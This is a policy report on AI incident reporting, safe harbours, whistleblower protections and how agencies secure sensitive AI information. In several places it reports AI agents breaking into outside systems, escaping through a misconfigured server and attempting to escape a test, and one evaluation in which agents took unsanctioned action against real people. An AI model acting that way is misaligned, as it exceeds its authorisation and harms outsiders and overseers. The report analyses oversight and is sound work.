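Near misses are harder to cover with mandatory reporting. They are valuable because they show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, and aviation has long had a system for collecting them. But a near miss usually leaves no victim and little trace outside the company, so officials can rarely prove that a company hid one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of one design, and that combination makes sense here. A government could require reports of clear control incidents and serious near misses, and make it easy and safe to report the rest.

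Several of the other recommendations address investigators' need for better attribution and for records. Outside researchers have alleged that OpenAI-linked agents were behind further incidents since July, but a victim who sees only an intrusion may be unable to tell whether an AI agent caused it, or whose. More reliable attribution would let victims report incidents that developers had missed or concealed. Anthropic could find its April break-in in July because it still had the transcripts, whereas a company that deleted them after 30 days would have had nothing to review.

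Independent investigations cost more and would slow companies down, which is a reason to reserve them for serious cases. Companies may soon have external auditors who could carry them out. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force's leaders and AI executives agreed to set deadlines for four goals of the White House accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. An auditor who already knew the company could start work within days of an incident. But that auditor might have approved the controls that failed, so a different outside investigator would be better for the worst cases.

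The last recommendation, that warnings reach other companies, addresses a gap in both California and Europe. A report that officials in Brussels keep to themselves may help them understand AI, but it won't prevent the same failure at another company. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident because OpenAI disclosed it publicly. In a confidential system, someone has to pass the warning on to other companies after removing anything that would help an attacker.

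### Candour against liability

The remaining recommendation, safe harbours, involves the hardest trade-off. As Hoefer observes, a candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. But liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents, and it is how victims get compensation. If reporting removed all liability, a company that carelessly broke into a hospital's computers could report the incident and owe the hospital nothing.

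This example uses invented numbers to show where a safe harbour would help most. Suppose an agent damages another company's systems, and reporting the incident would cost the developer $30 million in legal claims. If the developer hides it, the victim has a 50% chance of finding out, and the claims and penalties would then come to $80 million. Hiding the incident therefore costs $40 million on average, so the developer should report it even without a safe harbour.

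Now suppose the agent tries to escape from a test and fails. Reporting this exposes the developer to $2 million in legal costs and bad publicity. If it says nothing, there is a 1% chance that anyone will find out. With the same $80 million at stake, concealment costs $0.8 million on average, so the developer has a reason to stay quiet. Punishment alone would change that only if the penalty for hiding an event that hurt nobody exceeded $200 million. The government could get the same result by protecting the developer from most of the $2 million cost of reporting.

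A safe harbour is therefore most useful for near misses and other internal events, which have no victims who could lose out from it. The case for one is much weaker when an agent has harmed outsiders. The victims may find out anyway, as police departments and hacked companies often can, and strong penalties for hiding the incident could provide most of the incentive to report it.

Some protection could still make sense for those incidents if it covered the report and not the event. A court could exclude the report as evidence but let the victim sue using other evidence, such as the company's logs. The protection should end if a company reports late, lies or acts recklessly. Lawyers would argue about where these limits lie, but a narrow promise that courts enforce is probably worth more to a company than a broad one that a later administration might ignore.

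Kolt and colleagues recommended liability safe harbours in 2024 to overcome developers' reluctance to disclose. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggested something like a bond, in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A bond would not limit victims' legal claims, as a safe harbour could, but the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

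### Washington's changing position

The American government moved from threatening liability to offering relief in less than two months. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, reported on October 1, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). By mid-October the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

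On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter, describes these companies as ones affected by AI-driven attacks.

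Protecting the victims of an attack is very different from protecting the company whose model carried it out. A power company may hide a break-in because it fears a fine for weak security. Protecting it takes little away from anyone else, but protecting the developer could leave the power company to pay for the damage. The Chinese news site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) describes the advice as an incentive for AI developers to report, but it relies on one anonymous official. The accounts from Reuters and the think tank are more reliable, so the November advice is better evidence of a safe harbour for victims than of one for developers.

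A broader White House memo, dated December 7, asks agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, and to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can bring. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they disclose. That condition is sensible because it keeps the incentive to report without excusing companies from repairs.

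The memo can't provide all the legal protection a developer's lawyers would want. Federal agencies can promise not to punish a company, but they generally can't stop a hacked business from suing it or a state attorney general from investigating it. Congress can offer wider protection, and did so in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that share threat data with the government, but that protection has proved unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, wrote in November that the law would expire in December, while Stan reported that Congress had already let the protections lapse in January. A developer deciding whether to tell the government about its worst failure would want to know that the promise will outlast any lawsuit, and no American law yet guarantees that.

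## What can employees reveal that their companies do not report?

Managers and lawyers decide what goes into a company's safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports. An employee can tell officials directly what those documents leave out. An engineer may know that a reported test result is false, or that a manager cancelled a test because the result was likely to be bad. A cancelled test might leave no evidence for an auditor to find. Employees can also describe a danger that the company has no duty to disclose, such as one in a model below the compute threshold.

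Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often only the people who built a model can recognise its risks. They expect whistleblowers to remain a key source of information however good the government's other channels become. Most employees see only part of a company, though, so officials may find a tip most useful for deciding which records to request or which test to run.

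### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even using public facts. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but no law stopped another developer from offering similar ones.

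A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California's SB 53 has since prohibited developers from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that stops employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). But the ban covers only a limited group of employees. The problem of dangers that break no law has been harder to solve.

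### An engineer with no crime to report

Suppose an engineer in California tests an unreleased model and finds that, with a little jailbreaking, it will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Her managers add safeguards that she thinks hackers could easily get around, and they go ahead with the launch. The company hasn't lied to anyone or broken any American law. She warns the government, and the company fires her.

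This case is adapted from a hypothetical by Bullock and Arnold. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat her. The federal bill is only a proposal.

| | What an employee may report | Who may receive the report | How she could enforce her rights | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General California law | A violation of any federal, state or local law | Government agencies; managers, or colleagues who can correct the violation | Complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, or sue | Probably no protection |
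| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, if her job is to manage such risks | The attorney general; federal authorities; managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Sue the company | No protection unless she has reason to expect a far larger disaster |
| Federal bill | A violation of federal law; a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger"; a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators and law enforcement; the Attorney General; Congress; managers, or colleagues who can act | Complain to the Labor Department, then sue if it doesn't decide within 180 days | Probably protected |
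| EU law | A violation of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer's own channel; national authorities; the European AI Office | Sue in a national court | Protected only if the danger also breaks the AI Act |

### What California protects

Most employees of frontier companies work under California's general whistleblower law, as Winter and Bullock note. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks. If a company's framework promises not to release a model with a certain ability, releasing one could be a violation that an employee could report. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with less protection.

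Existing federal law would give the engineer little more protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who expose securities or shareholder fraud, but she has seen no fraud. She might have more protection if she worked in New York, which Sayidali and colleagues single out as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking.

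SB 53 does cover dangers that break no law, but only for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. The engineer probably qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a colleague who saw the same results while working on the model's speed probably wouldn't. Legislators narrowed eligibility in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

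The size of the danger is a bigger obstacle for her. SB 53 protects her warning only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. She might argue that an attack on the power grid could cost more than $1 billion, but she would be risking her job on a forecast of the damage from an attack that hasn't happened.

She would also have to choose the right office. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "attorney general" means California's or the country's. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) takes the term to mean California's. Reporting to California would probably be safe, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what would happen next.

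SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This should help when a middle manager is hiding bad news, but less when executives already know about the danger and have decided to launch anyway.

An employee can sue her company herself if it retaliates against her, although private citizens generally can't sue over other violations of SB 53, according to the National Law Review.

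### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would protect far more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts that Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries before, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

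However, the bill protects reports of a danger only when they allege a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove it. The engineer's employer could argue that it had responded by adding new safeguards, even if they were weak.

Gitau and colleagues may overstate the problem, because the bill also protects conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. The engineer could probably win by showing that she had good reason to think the safeguards would fail, though a lawyer couldn't promise her that she would win before she spoke up. The extra wording does discourage complaints about dangers a company is already handling well, but the words "substantial and specific" should screen out most weak complaints without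 it.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A law that protected every disclosure could let an angry employee give a company's technical secrets to a competitor and claim it was a warning. The bill would protect employees only when they report to officials or inside the company, so the risk depends mostly on whether the agency can receive tips securely. Bullock and Arnold add that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

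The bill doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if officials have ignored their reports, if they reasonably believe that official channels would be futile, or if they see an imminent and serious danger. The exception for ignored reports seems reasonable, since it gives the government the first chance to act. The exception for futility is riskier because anyone who distrusts the government could invoke it, and the details of a hacking method can't be made secret again after a newspaper prints them.

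### When the Labor Department does nothing

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. She would only have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration first.

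An administration friendly with the company might leave her complaint unanswered. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* therefore defends the bill's "kick-out" provision, which lets her take the case to a jury in federal court if the department hasn't issued a final decision after 180 days. The department could still hastily reject her claim on day 179, but it would have to take a public position. The essay argues more broadly that AI laws should keep working when the officials in charge are hostile to them.

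The court would decide only whether the company had punished her illegally. It couldn't order an agency to examine the model. If officials ignored her warning, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ignored repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud, she could take it to another agency or to Congress and the bill would still protect her.

Easier access to court will also attract some weak cases. Winter and Bullock concede that disgruntled former employees might bring frivolous lawsuits, but expect the extra cost to be marginal. That is surely true for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the bill applies to almost any business that pays workers, and covers the use of AI as well as its development, so a ten-person startup could face the same kind of lawsuit. Congress could reduce that cost by limiting the law to frontier developers, as California did, though it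 would then lose warnings from workers at other companies.

### Will Congress pass it?

The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to Policy Soup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. A draft of the much broader Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. By late August, none of these had become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed before a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

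Few people openly oppose the proposal. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry resistance in 2025, and one sponsor of the House version, the Republican Jay Obernolte, had also led the effort to block state AI laws. The proposal's slow progress shows that inexpensive, popular measures do not always pass quickly.

### Europe protects reports of lawbreaking

The EU generally protects people who report violations of its laws, including the AI Act since August 2026, but not people who report a danger that breaks no EU law. California's general law has a similar limit, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so more dangers could count as violations. Selling the engineer's model in Europe with safeguards that don't work might break the Act even if an American launch would be legal, and an employee in Paris could then be protected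 for reporting it. If the company had only tested the model internally, it would be harder to argue that it had broken any EU law.

The European AI Office has a dedicated whistleblower channel, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but if her employer fired her for doing so, a European court would have difficulty getting her job back. Winter and Bullock expect Europe to learn less from whistleblowers than the United States does, because most frontier companies are American. They recommend that the EU also protect people who report dangers when no law has been broken.

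### What an employee stands to lose

The value of double back pay to an AI researcher depends on whether courts count shares, which make up much of her pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with median pay receives half of it in cash and spends a year out of work. If a court counts only the cash, double back pay comes to about $557,000, which just replaces what she would have earned. If it counts the shares too, she gets about $1.1 million. Courts haven't settled how to treat shares that an employee hasn't yet earned outright, and she may have several years' worth. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

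Many AI researchers also depend on their employers for their visas. A foreign engineer who loses her job may have to leave the country long before any court rules on her case. The bill doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while her complaint is pending, but this would help only if immigration officials acted quickly.

Proving why a company fired someone is also difficult. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk raising concerns themselves. California law helps in such cases by having courts presume that punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.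 Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include the same rule.

The bill also seems to leave out some of the best witnesses, the researchers at outside organisations who test models before release. If the developer doesn't pay their organisation, they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. A large share of claims can fail because of definitions like this. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by two senators that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a subsidiary of the public company. Congress fixed that wording in 2010, eight years after it passed the law.

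Congress has continued to extend other whistleblower laws. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would protect contractors' employees from retaliation ordered by a federal official, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). Newsroom America reported that the bill was on the House's agenda on November 30. It could matter to AI companies that work for the government, but it wouldn't help an engineer whose own managers decided to fire her.

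### How much do insiders reveal in other industries?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where a whistleblowing employee's name became known, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

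Financial rewards seemed to make a difference. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees detected 41% of the frauds that came to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also excludes frauds that nobody discovered. Still, it is good evidence that employees find things that professional watchdogs miss.

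The SEC began paying for tips on a large scale after the 2008 financial crisis. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects. According to Bullock and Arnold, the programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025, an average of about $5 million each. These awards show that insiders' information helped the government win large cases, but they don't show how many of those cases it would have won without the tips.

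An AI version would have trouble matching such rewards. Even 30% of California's maximum fine of $1 million is only $300,000, or a little over six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The engineer with the dangerous model would get nothing, because her employer broke no law and would pay no fine. A government could pay her from public funds, but it would have to put a value on preventing a disaster that never happened, and employees would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

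SEC Rule 21F-17 is a more useful model. It prohibits companies from impeding people who want to talk to the SEC, even if no one was silenced, so the regulator can act against an intimidating contract before it deters anyone. Under the AI bill, such a contract couldn't take away an employee's rights, but an employee who didn't know this might still keep quiet.

False alarms could be more expensive with AI than in finance. If a mistaken tip led to a shutdown like the one Anthropic faced in June, the company could lose a lot of money and its customers could lose a tool they relied on. An honest employee can easily be wrong, for instance because she hasn't seen the safeguards another team is building. Officials should treat a tip as a reason to test the model or request documents before they restrict anything. That takes skilled staff, but it is much better than making employees afraid to report.

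### Who has used these channels?

The public doesn't yet know how often employees have made reports under SB 53. The law exempts their reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries by January 1, 2027, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes.

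Most of the insiders the public knows about went public themselves or talked to reporters. In February 2026 several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In October David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, published an essay that criticised the company's culture and called for safety measures closer to those of the nuclear industry (630 KHOW, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*). The sources who described dangerous unreleased models in November spoke to a journalist anonymously.

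Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect employees who speak to the press. Some employees may also have spoken to officials in confidence, without outsiders knowing. California's first summary of reports may be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that employees saw few dangers, were afraid to report, or mostly didn't qualify for protection.

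## How can agencies protect sensitive information and still use it?

Tips from employees, quarterly summaries and incident reports are useful only after an official reads them and gets the contents to someone who can act. Suppose a developer tells a federal agency that its unreleased model can break into the control software used by hundreds of water utilities. The report includes transcripts of the tests and a working attack. Officials have to warn the utilities and reach someone who can ask for a delay in the release, without letting the attack leak. The table shows how the report moves through the agency.

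| Step | What the agency needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | An encrypted way to receive files, and someone on duty | The company emails the attack to a general inbox, and nobody opens it until Monday |
| Check of source | A known contact at each developer, and a way to verify messages | Officials act on a forgery, or dismiss a genuine tip |
| Classification | Written rules on how secret each kind of information is | Officials rate the report so secret that the engineers who could fix the software can't read it |
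| Storage | Encrypted systems that record who opens each file | An intruder or a disloyal employee copies everything |
| Triage | Staff who can tell an urgent report from a routine one | The warning waits behind dozens of harmless ones |
| Expert analysis | People who can repeat the test, with computing power and access to the model | Officials have to take the company's word |
| Sharing | Agreements, made in advance, on who may receive what | The agency that protects water systems learns of the danger from the news |
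| Briefing | Someone who can explain the finding to an official with the power to act | The official hears a summary too vague to act on |

An agency can buy much of what it needs for intake and storage, because banks and hospitals have similar problems. Triage depends more on judgement and on having enough people. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports a month, two of them urgent, and an expert needs two days to analyse one properly. Analysing them all would take about 20 full-time experts. An agency with five can analyse 50 and has to set the other 150 aside after a quick look. If the quick look catches nine out of ten urgent reports, the agency will still miss one about every five months.

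California now has to work out how to protect sensitive information and still use it. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the state's early design choices. One of the study's co-authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so at least one person there is already familiar with the problem.

The last two steps went badly in Washington this spring. According to IFP, CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps defend power grids and water systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. IFP also found that policymakers seldom get briefings on frontier AI, because the government has few experts to give them, and that these briefings tend to be general and sanitised.

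### Learning by handling real reports

Winter and Bullock argue that agencies should start early because they learn this work by handling routine reports. This is plausible, since many of the likely failures are mundane. Two agencies may find that their secure networks can't exchange files, or that a lawyer has to approve every transfer. Officials could fix either problem in a quiet month, but in an emergency each could delay them by days. Winter and Bullock add that an inexperienced agency would also put companies' secrets at greater risk.

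Routine work can also teach officials to skim, and after a hundred dull summaries they may miss something important in the next one. Agencies also lose experience when people leave, and the American testing centre has had trouble keeping even its leaders. According to ABC News, it hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

Drills can teach some of the same skills without putting secrets at risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a CISA partnership with industry has already run exercises on AI and cyberattacks. But agencies can't learn from a drill whether a developer will hand over an embarrassing document.

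A harder objection is that an agency that starts collecting information early will hold secrets when it is least able to protect them. It could reduce this risk by first collecting information that would do limited damage if it leaked, such as the dates of large training runs. It could ask for working attacks and details of how companies protect their model weights after outside experts had tried to break into its systems. Winter and Bullock give a good reason to start soon, but an agency can do that without collecting everything at once.

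### What the law keeps confidential

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court removed the requirement to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies as confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate law, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorisation.

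These rules should protect most of what a developer reports. They give less protection to the government's own test results, since an agency doesn't "obtain" a finding it produced itself. Officials who want to withhold those results usually need another reason, such as national security classification.

SB 53's exemption from California's public records law covers incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of risks from internal use, according to the text published by CounselStack. State officials may pass incident and employee reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They don't have to share a report, and an official who forwards one that later leaks will probably get more blame than one who never shared it. Legislators could correct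 this by requiring the state to forward the most serious reports to a federal agency that can protect them.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it properly, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion limits what a thief can steal, but it could destroy evidence of a slow trend. An AI model's failed escape attempt that looks trivial in 2026 might look like the first of many by 2028. Officials could get most of the security benefit and keep most of the useful evidence by deleting the technical details and keeping a short record of what happened.

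Confidentiality law restrains officials and people who file records requests. It does nothing to stop a hacker.

### The break-in at a chemical security database

For years, American companies that held dangerous chemicals had to tell the government what they stored and how they guarded it. They reported this through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA. In January 2024, an intruder got into the system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

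CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the intruder took any data. But it couldn't rule out that the intruder had seen chemical inventories, assessments of each site's weaknesses, security plans and personal details of people who had applied for access to the sites. It notified the companies in June, about five months after the break-in. CISA was still storing this information even though it could no longer operate the programme, because Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

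The case is good evidence that a government database can become a target even when a cybersecurity agency runs it. It is weaker evidence against collecting information at all, because encryption may have prevented a serious loss. Storing everything in one place could be more dangerous for AI. With a central file, a spy could learn how six developers protect their model weights through one break-in, instead of having to break into six companies, some of them very well defended.

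Agencies can therefore protect sensitive files best by not holding them. IFP wants the American testing centre to place staff inside frontier companies so that the government knows more about their projects and safety cultures. Those staff could also read the most sensitive documents on site and take away only their conclusions. But the company would control much of what they saw, and officials who worked there for years might come to share its views.

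When an agency has to hold secrets, it can limit each file to the people who need it and log every time someone opens one. It can store working attacks in secure rooms, on computers with no outside connection. It can also require security clearances, which involve a government investigation of an employee's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Winter and Bullock point out that no AI company has anything like the government's decades of experience with this system. But clearances can take months, and generally only American citizens can get them, which excludes many of the best AI researchers. An agency that required a clearance for every job would protect its information well but might have few people who could understand it.

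Newer technology may let agencies and developers exchange fewer secrets when testing a model. NIST's *Announcement* says the testing centre agreed to research the idea with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes earlier work on it by OpenMined staff and people from Anthropic and the British institute. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look inside. The developer puts in its model, and the agency puts in its test questions. Only the agreed results come out, so the developer never sees the questions and the agency never sees the weights. This would suit a classified test of a model's knowledge about biological weapons. It would be less useful for the water report, because an analyst would need to read how the model carried out the attack,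 which a score wouldn't show.

Agencies that run their own tests can also cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that its AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. An agency that repeats a developer's most dangerous experiment needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

### Who inside government needs to know?

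No single agency has all the skills to deal with the water report. IFP would make the testing centre the hub for AI expertise and have it supply analysis on cyberattacks to the NSA and CISA, on biology to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on finance to the Treasury. CSET suggests that the centre or the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies that can act on them.

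These agencies need different levels of detail. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers disclose some dangerous capabilities to only part of the government. The hub could also write several versions of a document. Its own analysts would need the full transcripts, CISA would need to know which software is vulnerable and how to detect an attack, and the utilities would need only repair instructions. The shorter versions take time and skill to write, but they let far more people help and would do less damage if leaked.

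Agencies also have to agree on who is in charge. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the testing centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and one official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, Reuters reported. The move could give analysts a shorter path to someone with authority. IFP has asked for a similar direct line from the centre to a senior White House or cabinet official. But if the centre's most experienced people leave to provide that line, fewer will be left to do the analysis.

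The government should also share some information with the companies. Winter and Bullock note that developers may need to know what foreign spies are after. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because sharing it would expose its source, but says agencies can still teach companies how the government protects its own facilities.

### Sharing with allies

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's cyber capabilities trailed those of leading American models. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so the test shows that the two teams can still work together quickly. But this was an easy case, because neither government had to reveal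 its own companies' secrets.

Sharing test results is harder for an unreleased American model, because its developer would have to trust two governments with them, and either could leak them. Intelligence services often deal with this problem by letting whoever supplied a piece of information decide who else may see it, and AI agencies could adopt the same rule. UK AISI has also described agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data, so it may learn some things directly from developers that the US government doesn't pass on.

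Article 78 lets the European Commission and EU member states share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. For now, the EU has more legal power to demand information from developers, while Britain and the United States have more experience testing models, so both sides would have something to offer.

### Can developers warn each other legally?

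A warning to other developers can prevent harm faster than a report to the government, as Anthropic's review of its tests after the Hugging Face breach showed. Antitrust law generally lets competitors warn one another about a hazard, but it restricts agreements to limit what they sell. If one developer tells another that its agents escaped through a badly configured server, the warning is probably legal. If both then agree to delay their next models until spring, they may have broken the law, even if the delay makes everyone safer. Developers discussing safety can easily move from sharing warnings to making such agreements.

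On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement, based on company leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Executives who say similar things in public haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers may have trouble proving their case. Even so, a lawsuit like this gives company lawyers a reason to keep engineers off calls with rivals.

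Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because companies can probably exchange warnings under current law but would take a real legal risk if they agreed to slow down together.

As an alternative to an antitrust safe harbour, Winter and Bullock suggest official guidance on what safety information developers may share through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Regulators can issue guidance quickly, but private customers could still sue. Congress could prevent those suits by passing an exemption, though companies might use a broad one to cover ordinary collusion. When the US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance on sharing warnings seems the better first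 step, since it would cover the most useful exchanges without deciding whether companies may agree to slow down.

An agency could also act as a go-between. Each developer would report to the agency, which would remove the names and pass the lesson on, so competitors wouldn't have to speak to each other. Kolt and colleagues caution that readers may still guess which company a report came from, because the tests it describes can identify the developer. With only about half a dozen frontier developers in the country, the tests often would. Removing the names would still protect a company from publicity, even if its rivals suspected it was the source.

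Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may instead allow companies to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would regularly bring competitors together, so it would need clear antitrust rules before its first meeting.

### Budgets and staff

The American testing centre has a very small budget for the work these proposals would give it. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP estimates that the centre actually has about $15 million a year, including a temporary loan from a government technology fund. ABC News reports that the British institute has about eight times the $10 million figure.

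| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Up to $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | At IFP's cost per person, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and nothing else |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff, by its own count in 2025 |
| European AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125, by the Commission's count in 2025 |
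| US centre as IFP proposes | At least $84 million | 184 |

The European figure includes people who promote AI research and investment, so the number who supervise frontier developers is smaller. Winter and Bullock also blame slow hiring in Brussels and political pressure to balance staff nationalities.

IFP arrived at $84 million by listing the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre and estimating how many people each would take. It assumed a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. That comes to about $351,000 per person, or $64.7 million for 184 people. Adding 10% for overhead brings this to $71.1 million. Contracts and grants add 10% of that amount and computing power adds 8%, for a total of about $84 million.

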